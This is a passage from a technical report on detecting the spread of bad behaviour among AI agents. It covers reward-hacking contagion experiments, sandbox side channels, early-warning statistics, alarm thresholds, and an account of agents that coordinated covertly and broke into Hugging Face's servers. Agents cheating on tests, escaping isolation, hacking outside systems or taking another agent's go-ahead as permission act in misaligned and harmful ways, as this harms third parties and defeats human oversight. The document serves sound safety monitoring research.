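*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on adoption. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round. Of these, 80% ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test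 pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' previous submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a more controlled test, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's rate was high even with no example to copy because the file's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

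The probability of adoption also depended on what accompanied the cheat. These results come from separate experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, no warning | 76% |
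| An unmarked cheat and one warning from an honest teammate | 15% |
| An unmarked cheat and two warnings | 2.5% |

If each cheater had six contacts, as in the faking example, only the warnings would bring R below 1. In another experiment, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was marked "accepted", compared with 20% if it was unmarked.

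Vaid's results also suggest that an agent stays affected after it moves to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Restarting an agent therefore seems to remove most of the effect, at least when its notes don't recommend cheating.

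### A cheat in a network

To measure how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

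Vaid doesn't calculate a reproduction number (R), and one would be hard to estimate from these figures. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 cheaters. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it couldn't have directly influenced most of the 21. Vaid suggests that failing teammates may have contributed, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The number of cheaters then grew by about 40% a round, but attributing all of this growth to copying would overestimate R.

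R can also differ greatly between tasks. In networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If the 2% figure includes these agents, part of the gap between 44% and 2% is due to the choice of problem rather than the neighbours.

### Starting a harmful plan and continuing one

Testing agents in isolation measures how often a behaviour starts, whereas R depends on how often agents pick it up from others. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. They built 20 simulated tasks, such as handling refunds or releasing software, and ran each in three versions. Agents received a legitimate request, a malicious request, or the instruction "Continue" with a record of unfinished work that was about to end in a prohibited action.

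| Model | Harmful action, normal task | Malicious request | Inherited unsafe work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never started a harmful plan often finished one that was already in progress. They were also more likely to do this than to obey a direct request for the same harm, although for Qwen the difference was a single task.

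Each percentage comes from 20 runs, one per task, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A modified model with weakened safeguards wrote the unsafe histories, and the agents received them as their own earlier work. They would probably give less weight to a message from an unfamiliar agent, so the adoption rate between real agents may be lower.

An agent can also avoid harm without recovering. When DeepSeek's model inherited only part of a history, it took no prohibited action in any of 60 runs, but it never completed the safe alternative. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved. A monitor who counted those agents as recovered would underestimate how long agents stay affected.

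### Contacts that nobody knows about

A monitor can only count contacts through known channels, so it can underestimate R. If the logs show one contact an hour, each contact has a 0.4 probability of passing on the behaviour, and an agent keeps the behaviour for 2 hours, the estimated R is 0.8. This appears safe because it is below 1. But if a hidden channel adds another contact an hour, the true R is 1.6.

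Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in 14 public set-ups for testing agents that are supposed to work separately. With mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they started two environments with default settings and passed three messages from one to the other. Cutting the receiving environment off from the network stopped this. Another set-up, Harbor, gave each environment its own network and blocked the same kind of transfer. In the scoring stage of a third, SWE-bench Pro, two attempts at a task could overwrite each other's files.

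The researchers supplied the addresses themselves and used no language model in these checks, so the audit shows that channels exist but not that agents would find them. An operator can run a similar check by placing a random string in one environment and trying to read it from all the others. The check should also cover environments that run one after another, because files and accounts can outlast the agents that used them.

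Wu and colleagues wrote their paper after reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. They used essentially the same formula for R but measured only part of it, harmful action after exposure. They say they did not show a self-sustaining outbreak, in which agents find a channel, pass on an unsafe plan and get others to pass it on.

### Estimating R from logs

Tracing cases gives the most direct estimate. For each newly affected agent, the monitor identifies the affected agents whose work that agent had read beforehand. It then counts how many new cases each earlier agent led to. The first few affected agents may be unusual, so it is better to count over the next generations of cases, as *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) does in its simulations.

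If the logs don't show who read what, the monitor can estimate R from the growth rate. In the earlier example of 600 office agents, 15 more agents than usual shared a folder on day 4, and 45 more than usual did on day 6, so the excess tripled in two days. If an agent typically passes on the habit after one day, R is about √3, or 1.7. If it takes two days, R is 3. Both estimates are above 1, but they assume that copying caused the growth. If the approval process got slower every day, agents could have reacted to the delays independently, in which case R would be zero.

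Because R is an average, it can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated malicious instructions spreading between personal assistants through shared documents. A chain stopped when an assistant failed to remember the instructions or to copy them into what it wrote. In larger simulations, the instructions still reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps. If most affected agents pass a behaviour to nobody and a few pass it to many, outbreaks often die out by chance even when R is above 1. In that case, finding the few spreaders matters more than finding every case.

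A behaviour can also change as it spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed self-spreading ideas along chains of agents whose conversations were wiped between meetings. Some ideas lost most of their original content within ten meetings but spread just as well. A monitor that searched for the original wording would wrongly indicate that the outbreak was over. They judge the overall risk "real but currently limited", partly because a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune.

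Honest work can lower R by crowding out bad examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each coding agent uses earlier programs as examples, provided they passed an automatic check that cheats can also pass. While cheats are rare, the reproduction number is

R = k · θ / u

where k is the number of examples, θ the probability that an agent cheats when one example is a cheat, and u the probability that it passes the check when none is. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents pass 80% of the time and 1.67 if they pass 30% of the time. The same habit can therefore die out on easy tasks and grow on hard ones. Hu and colleagues estimated an R above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the examples contained comments justifying the cheat, and in those chains cheating did increase.

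Their ranking of models is almost the reverse of Vaid's. After seeing cheats of one type, Claude Opus 4.7 produced them in 52–85% of its programs, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed the check and could try again, it cheated 15–25% of the time. An operator can't take the probability of adoption from a published ranking and should measure it with the population's own models, tasks and feedback.

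### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Suppose mishaps regularly cause a few agents to start faking results. Every hour, half of the affected agents return to normal, while each affected agent causes an average of c others to start faking. If a mishap adds 10 extra fakers, the expected excess an hour later is 10 × (0.5 + c), which is six when c = 0.1 and nine when c = 0.4. When c = 0.5, new cases replace the recoveries and the excess doesn't shrink. The population is then at its tipping point, where R is 1, because each affected agent stays affected for two hours on average and converts 0.5 others per hour.

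The slowdown also appears in the ordinary ups and downs of the count. When disturbances fade quickly, this hour's count says little about the next one. When they linger, a high count usually follows another high count. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before:

ρ = Σ [x(t) − m] · [x(t + 1) − m] / Σ [x(t) − m]²

where x(t) is the reading at time t and m the average. If the same share of every disturbance remains after each step and new shocks are random, ρ equals that share, as *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives. In the example:

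| New cases per affected agent per hour | R | Autocorrelation | Time for a disturbance to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.6 hours |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 13.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never |

Fluctuations also grow, because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. The variance is 3.4 times as large at an autocorrelation of 0.9 as at 0.6. Scientists call this loss of resilience critical slowing down. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes rising variance and autocorrelation as common signs of it in many complex systems.

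This is useful for monitoring because it requires only an hourly count, without knowledge of the contacts or the probability of adoption. The signal can also appear while R is still below 1.

But estimating the autocorrelation takes many readings. The standard error is roughly √[(1 − ρ²)/n], where ρ is the autocorrelation and n is the number of readings. With one day of hourly counts, the standard error for an autocorrelation of 0.8 is about 0.12, too large to distinguish it from 0.9. Two weeks of counts reduce the error to 0.03. The monitor would need about two weeks of counts both before and after the change, and the population might tip in the meantime.

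### A community that can collapse

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in CIVA, a simulated community of language-model agents. The main experiments began with 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Every day, each agent chose one of three factories to work in and received an equal share of that factory's output. An agent that couldn't cover its daily needs was removed. Agents could also send messages, give each other resources, attack each other and raise new members.

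The researchers changed the agents' values by adding a short description to their prompts, such as one telling them to be indifferent to others' needs. When every agent rejected benevolence in this way, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power kept the population small, while rejecting tradition produced a brief boom.

In further runs, the communities started with 3 to 33 agents, and each agent had a 50% chance of receiving the changed value. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far the normal population was above the size at which a community tends to collapse, and calculated the population's day-to-day autocorrelation.

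| Value that about half the agents rejected | Autocorrelation | Distance from the collapse point, in agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
| Power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

As the theory predicts, communities closer to collapse had higher autocorrelation. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the conditions after the runs had ended and did not use the indicator as a warning. They calculated it only from runs that did not collapse, so the figures can't show whether autocorrelation rises before a collapse. The agents' values also stayed the same throughout each run, so no community was gradually approaching a tipping point.

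The differences are too small for an operator to rely on. With 100 daily readings from one community, the standard error would be about 0.017, twice the gap between the unchanged communities and those that rejected benevolence. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in a mathematical model, where autocorrelation can already be so close to 1 that a further rise is hard to detect.

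Some of the autocorrelation probably has nothing to do with recovery. A community that starts with three agents and grows steadily has similar populations on neighbouring days, however well it would absorb a shock. The results for tradition also don't fit the simple model, which predicts that an autocorrelation of 0.958 from one day to the next will fall to about 0.68 after nine days. The measured value had fallen to around zero or below by then.

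A proper test would start with a normal community and change the agents' values one at a time. Each day, the monitor would calculate autocorrelation using only the data collected so far. The researchers would then check whether autocorrelation rose before collapses and stayed steady in communities where they had not changed any values.

### When slow recovery gives no warning

Some populations tip without slowing down first. Suppose about ten agents normally have a habit, and it takes over once 60 do. If several well-connected agents happen to pick it up on the same afternoon, the number could jump past 60 even though the population had been recovering as quickly as ever. Critical slowing down appears when conditions gradually weaken recovery, so it does not precede a chance jump like this one. It may also be absent before an abrupt change of conditions, such as giving every agent a new model.

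*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and autocorrelation can also rise merely because outside disturbances have changed, which can cause a false alarm. If customers' requests start to arrive in week-long waves, the agents' workload will become more autocorrelated even if the population is stable. The signal also appears only in measurements closely connected to whatever is about to tip, so the number of messages might show no signal while tolerance of cheating is close to its tipping point.

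Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether the signal is useful in practice for honey bee colonies. They first checked that three mathematical models of a colony have a tipping point at which the signal should exist, then simulated one of the models with random disturbances. They found no lasting significant signal in one-year records, however often they sampled. In much longer records with frequent sampling, the signal became detectable after about 1,600 days, far too late for a beekeeper.

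They also analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while treatment protected the other five. The researchers measured how steadily each indicator changed over time and whether this separated the two groups. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
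| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Autocorrelation often rose in hives that were about to collapse, but it also rose in healthy ones. The plain average did best, but with five hives in each group, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.19 in either direction, so the experiment can't show which indicator is better. It does show that a signal predicted by sound theory can appear in real data without helping to decide which colony needs attention.

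Someone monitoring agents has some advantages over a beekeeper. Logs can record the behaviour itself, while hive temperature is only a rough sign of a colony's strength. An operator can also run hundreds of test populations. But sampling more often won't necessarily improve measurements of recovery. If disturbances take a week to fade, a month of logs contains only about four recoveries, even with a reading every second.

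## Setting alarm thresholds and testing a detector

Proverbio and colleagues found with beehives that a real warning signal can still be useless as an alarm. An operator who has chosen a score for agents must decide how high it can rise before triggering an alarm, then test whether the alarms indicate abnormal behaviour.

### From 0.1% to 240 false alarms a day

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 agents every hour and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds low. It raises

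10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240

false alarms a day. If a harmful event happens once a month and triggers one alarm, only about one alarm in 7,200 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 40 hours of work a day, and the people doing it would soon stop expecting to find anything. In a trial with 100 agents, the same detector would raise only two or three false alarms a day, so the problem may not appear until launch.

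Raising the threshold is a poor solution on its own. The population produces 7.2 million checks a month, so to limit false alarms to one a month, the detector could raise only one in 7.2 million checks. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have to be more than five standard deviations above the mean, and a behaviour that is just starting will rarely score that high. The operator would also need many months of normal records to confirm such a low rate.

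### What fewer false alarms cost in lead time

Suppose a bad habit starts with one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every six hours. Harm begins after ten doublings, or 60 hours, when about 1,000 agents have the habit. The detector flags an affected agent in half of its hourly checks. The operator can also have a language model read each flagged log as a second check, which dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. If false alarms are independent of each other, the operator can expect roughly these results:

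| Alarm when | False alarms | First real alarm | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector flags any agent | 240 a day | 2 hours | 58 hours |
| The second check confirms a flag | 12 a day | 2 hours | 58 hours |
| The detector flags the same agent two hours in a row | 7 a month | 5 hours | 55 hours |
| The detector flags at least 24 agents in the same hour | 1 a year | 26 hours | 34 hours |
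| The second check confirms at least 5 agents in the same hour | 3 every two years | 16 hours | 44 hours |

The 58 hours in the top row are mostly theoretical, because by then the real alarm is one of about 20 alarms. Pooling the flags across agents removes almost all the false alarms. The detector normally flags about ten agents an hour, and that number rarely reaches 24 by chance. But about 20 agents have the habit by the time the pooled alarm sounds. Combining pooling with the second check recovers ten of the lost hours, because there are fewer false flags to hide the real ones.

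Real results would be worse than the table, mainly because false alarms are not independent. An agent with an unusual job may look odd every hour. If a normal agent that has just been flagged has a 30% chance of being flagged again an hour later, requiring two flags in a row leaves 72 false alarms a day instead of one every four days. Pooling has the same weakness when something affects many agents at once. If the rate of false flags doubles to 0.2% during one busy hour each day, pooling gives a false alarm about every five days. The second check may also be less accurate than the table assumes. LumiMAS's classifier removed only about 60% of false alarms, which would leave 96 a day here.

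Pooling also misses any harm that one agent can do alone. For actions that would be serious the first time, such as deleting a customer database, the operator needs a separate rule that a single agent can trigger.

### The time between false alarms

If each check has a probability α of raising a false alarm, the average number of checks between false alarms is 1/α. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains that a control chart with limits at three standard deviations has an α of 0.0027, so it averages 370 checks between false alarms. With hourly readings, that is about 15 days. But half of the gaps are shorter than 257 checks, and one in ten is shorter than 40. An operator who gave each of 10,000 agents its own chart would get an average of 27 false alarms an hour.

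SQC Online's *About Control Charts* points out that the figure of 370 assumes normal, independent readings, but data from agents often violate both assumptions. Many quantities in logs, such as the time an agent takes to finish a task, have a long tail of high values. If such a quantity follows an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, a reading exceeds the upper limit about once in 55 checks.

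Readings from agents with memory also tend to resemble the previous ones, so a short reference window shows only part of the normal range. For example, if successive hourly readings have an autocorrelation of 0.9 and the operator sets the limits from a single day, more than one in ten later readings will fall outside those limits even though the agents' underlying behaviour has not changed.

It is safer to take the threshold directly from healthy runs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, did this for a detector that reads the log of a single agent and predicts whether its task will fail. They recorded the highest score in each of n successful runs, sorted these values from lowest to highest, and set the threshold just above the value in position

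k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is now the share of healthy runs that may raise an alarm. With 136 healthy runs and α = 10%, k is 124, so 12 of the 136 runs exceed the threshold. The readings within a run need not be normal or independent, because each run contributes only its maximum. For α = 1%, the operator needs at least 99 healthy runs.

The method guarantees the chosen false alarm rate only on average, and only if future runs resemble those used to set the threshold. With a target of 10%, the rate on new runs was between 7% and 13%. After an update, new runs may no longer resemble the earlier ones at all. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on log analysis, that logs keep changing with software updates and configuration. An operator should therefore assume that a threshold is no longer valid after any change to the software, prompts or model.

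### Testing a detector against a fixed onset

The experiment proposed earlier for the delivery riders can be used to test any detector. The operator simulates runs with and without the behaviour, defines its onset and the harm in advance, and sets some runs aside for the final test. If the onset isn't fixed in advance, the operator may choose a later one that makes the alarms look early. The operator should report lead time, misses and false alarms together, because a detector can improve on one by doing worse on the others.

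In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied small teams of agents working on mathematics, programming and research questions. They first marked the onset of each failure as the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. They then trained a small model, AgentForesight-7B, to read a run step by step and raise an alarm at that error, and compared it with general-purpose models on 163 failed and 169 healthy runs.

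| Model | Alarms before the error | At the error | One step later | More than one step later | Failures missed | False alarms in healthy runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentForesight-7B | 2% | 40% | 35% | 22% | 23% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 48% | 15% | 6% | 13% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 35% | 11% | 2% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 39% | 8% | 2% | 12% | 86% |

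Half of the alarms that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash raised in failed runs came before the error, but both models also raised alarms in most of the healthy runs, so many of the early alarms probably came early by chance. AgentForesight-7B's alarms typically came one step after the error, which can still be in time. When Zhang and colleagues took the 163 failed runs back to the step AgentForesight-7B had identified and let the agents continue, 107 succeeded, though some of those might have succeeded on any second attempt.

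A detector can also catch every failure too late to be useful. In the PrefixGuard tests, a standard statistical method that looked for an unusual mix of actions caught all failures in three of the four collections of runs, but with only 4–8% of the run left on average, which is three steps or fewer. PrefixGuard gave more warning, but it missed more failures when trained to warn earlier. On customer-service tasks, the version trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failures with 17% of the run left on average, while the version trained to look 15 steps ahead caught 86% with 38% left.

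An average lead time can hide missed failures if it leaves them out. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports that in failed runs that received a warning, 47–64% of tokens came after the first warning, depending on the difficulty of the task. Huang and colleagues instead include missed failures, counting each as a lead time of zero. If a detector catches one failure in ten with half the run left, its average lead is 50% of the run by the first method and 5% by the second.

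Even a good detector may have little lead time if the signal appears late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* presents mathematical models in which the usual signs of critical slowing down may emerge only very close to the tipping point. The operator should therefore report the whole range of lead times, since an average can conceal that some runs had two days' warning and others had none.

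Separate test runs may still repeat tasks from the training set. Huang and colleagues kept their test runs separate, but every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. Their results therefore measure how well PrefixGuard works on new attempts at familiar tasks, while a population in use will also meet unfamiliar ones.

### Harmless surprises as controls

If all the healthy runs in a test are uneventful, a detector can score well by flagging anything new. The test should therefore include healthy runs with a new tool, a sudden rush of customers or a reworded prompt, as well as runs where agents correct their own mistakes. AgentForesight-7B raised only four false alarms, three of them in mathematics runs where the agent checking the answer briefly got it wrong and then corrected itself.

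The 2% false alarm rate is probably lower than it would be in real use, because Zhang and colleagues removed every run with a tool error from the healthy set. Tools often fail in practice without ruining the task.

The operator also needs many healthy runs. If a detector raises no false alarms in n healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 healthy runs with no false alarms. Each kind of harmless surprise needs enough runs of its own.

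### An early warning that pointed the wrong way

The developer JEONSEWON tried to predict failures in teams of agents from how quickly their messages stopped adding new information (*I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*). JEONSEWON hypothesized that a team runs out of new information just before it gets stuck, and fixed the signals, the data split and the success criterion in advance. An automatic check stopped the program if the code that calculated the signal could read the outcomes.

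The signal's AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing and below the standard of 0.80. Each run's score was the highest value the signal reached, and longer runs have more chances to reach a high value, so the score mostly measured run length, with a correlation of 0.86. When JEONSEWON used the average instead, the AUROC fell to 0.42. This happened because teams also stop producing new information when they are finishing their work, so successful runs showed the decline more strongly than failed ones.

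The experiment doesn't completely rule out the idea. The language model that judged which runs had failed disagreed with human judges in about a third of the cases they had both assessed. A second signal, based on messages going round in circles, was barely tested because only one of seven systems had logged who sent messages to whom. Still, the result is a good reason to include run length as a rival detector in every test, because a detector that predicts failure no better than run length adds nothing.

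### Planted anomalies and unprompted ones

Experimenters often plant the behaviour they want to detect, as Helm and colleagues did with a phrase, so that they know exactly when and where it started. Unprompted behaviour is usually less clear-cut. It may begin in several agents at once, in different words and for reasons that look sensible, and people may disagree even afterwards about when it started.

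A detector that finds planted anomalies may have learned to recognise traces of the insertion rather than the anomalies themselves. Zhang and colleagues created some of their failure examples by inserting an error into a healthy run, and took others from runs that had failed on their own. They scored detection from 0 to 100, with the score rising when the exact step of the error was found and falling for alarms at any other step.

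| Tasks | Failures with a planted error | AgentForesight-7B's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 100% | 79 |
| Mathematics | 84% | 77 |
| Research questions | 31% | 49 |

The tasks differ in other ways, so planting may not explain the gap. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on research questions than on the other tasks, so research questions aren't harder for every detector. As evidence against planting as the explanation, AgentForesight-7B found the exact step in 58% of cases on an outside collection of failed runs, about the same as on its own test set. That collection contains no healthy runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

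Planted failures can also be more serious than usual. Zhang and colleagues discarded planted errors from which the agents recovered, so every remaining error ruined the task. A population's bad habits may do little damage at first, which is when an operator would most like to notice them.

A good compromise is to plant the conditions and let the behaviour develop by itself, as Vaid's cheating experiments did by giving agents a faulty test. Some simulated populations would start cheating, at times the experimenter didn't choose, and others wouldn't. Someone then has to mark the onset in each run without seeing the detector's scores, which is slower but makes the result much more convincing. If an operator tests with both planted anomalies and ones that develop by themselves, the results should stay separate, because a high average could come entirely from the planted ones.

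### How far simulations carry over

Shymanski and colleagues call social simulations with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", citing assessments that found the agents' behaviour inconsistent and biased. The age of the models is one problem for anyone testing a detector. Helm and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and nearly three quarters of the web-browsing runs in the PrefixGuard tests date from 2023. Newer models make different mistakes and may describe them more convincingly.

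The tasks are often too simple as well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its collection of failures doesn't fully cover software development, tasks that rely heavily on tools, or long projects in which agents interact mainly through files and memory. A habit could spread without messages in these settings, and testing a detector only on conversations might not show whether it can find such a habit.

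Small changes in a prompt can also determine whether abnormal behaviour appears at all, as in the medical simulation described earlier. Testing a detector with one wording gives little indication of how it will perform with another, so operators should test several wordings and report the result for the worst one as well as the average.

Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment that trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly, in which the models' awareness of their situation made it unclear how much of the improvement was real. In a simulated population, agents that suspect a test might behave unusually well, leaving too few bad runs to test the detector on. They might also act out the scenario they think they have been given, and produce a more obvious version of the behaviour than would occur in practice. Operators can make tests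 more realistic by building them from copies of real tasks, then compare simple counts, such as tool calls per task, with those from the live population. A reasoning trace that mentions a test is a reason to discard the run, but agents may suspect a test without mentioning it.

A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success. A detector that can't find a planted habit among 50 simple agents is unlikely to find a subtle one among 10,000. Success only justifies testing the detector on the live population. Because normal behaviour is plentiful there, the operator can measure the false alarm rate directly by running the detector for a month without acting on its alarms.

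Misses and lead times are much harder to measure in real use. If one harmful event occurs each month, a detector that catches all 12 in its first year could still have a true miss rate of up to 22%. The operator should save the full logs of every incident, including those the detector missed, and replay them through each new version of the detector before deploying it.

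## From alarm to decision: the OpenAI agent incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, but agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but none of these sightings led to a lasting stop.

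Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July, including what staff knew and did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, focus on the agents between 7 and 13 July. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI. They received roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out deception.

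### From a request for help to a break-in

The agents could download software from a shared package store, one of the few services they could reach. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those are probably impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

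The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for information about the scorer. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents obtained their answers.

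Interaction between the agents was essential to the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task because the results would help the others. They believe a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the same milestones, even if it had run for a long time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

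### How much warning each signal gave

Each lead time below is the time from a signal to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first received internal data from a Hugging Face server. The times come from OpenAI's report, which gives no hour for the signals of 26 May and 27 June.

| Time (UTC) | Signal | Who noticed at the time | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May, 17:06 | First note asking other agents for help | Apparently nobody | 59 days |
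| About 26 May | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | About 45 days |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, traced to agents using the board | On-call staff | About 14 days |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Outage of the package store, then signs that someone had taken control of it | Incident responders | 5.4 days |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First message in the rebuilt store | Apparently nobody | 2.5 days |
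| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Apparently nobody | 19 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual activity linked to the store's credentials | Security staff | −8.3 days |

The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came more than a week after the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

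These lead times depend heavily on which harm counts as the first. On 9 July, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. If that was the first harm, the new message board gave only 16 hours' warning and the shared credentials came a day too late. If damage to OpenAI's own systems counts, the alert of 27 June was also late, because agents had gained administrator access to the package store the evening before. Agents had also used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face on 26 May, although OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

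The alert of 19 July did give warning of a different harm. Agents were already breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, and 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

### Measures that would have moved, in hindsight

Almost every message on the main July board began with the letters "zz". Nobody would have known to look for this prefix, though a program could easily have counted it. It is fairer to ask which measures a careful operator might have set up without knowing what was coming.

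The most promising signal is the number of different agents writing to the same place, like the count of agents sharing folders in the earlier office example. The package store was for downloading software, so hardly any agents should have been writing to it. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one on the main board, and 76 agents had posted 1,953 within six. An alarm set at ten agents would have sounded in the early hours of 9 July, several hours before the Modal break-in and about two days before the one at Hugging Face.

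Before the July rebuild, however, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the store, so its records may not have shown which agent made each entry. Separate credentials would solve this.

The volume of messages would have been a weaker signal. The part of the store that held the main board eventually contained about 20 million files and directories, but only about 1.2 million belonged to the board. Most of those were fragments of files that agents had split to send. The rest of the activity also seemed largely related to cheating, so a sudden rise would still have deserved attention. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and anyone estimating a reproduction number from message growth would have mistaken some of these launches for spread.

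Knowing which tasks were unsolved would have told a monitor where to look. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have listed these tasks before launch. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. An operator with limited time could have started by reading the traces of agents that had an unsolved task and a large reasoning budget. Vaid's experiments with a faulty test point to the same risk.

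Early warning had to come from the agents' use of the channel, when most of their messages were still about their tasks and the scorer. Measuring participation in the attack would have been too late, because the share of active agents taking part jumped from about 20% to more than 90% on 11 July, after an agent showed that the first break-in had worked.

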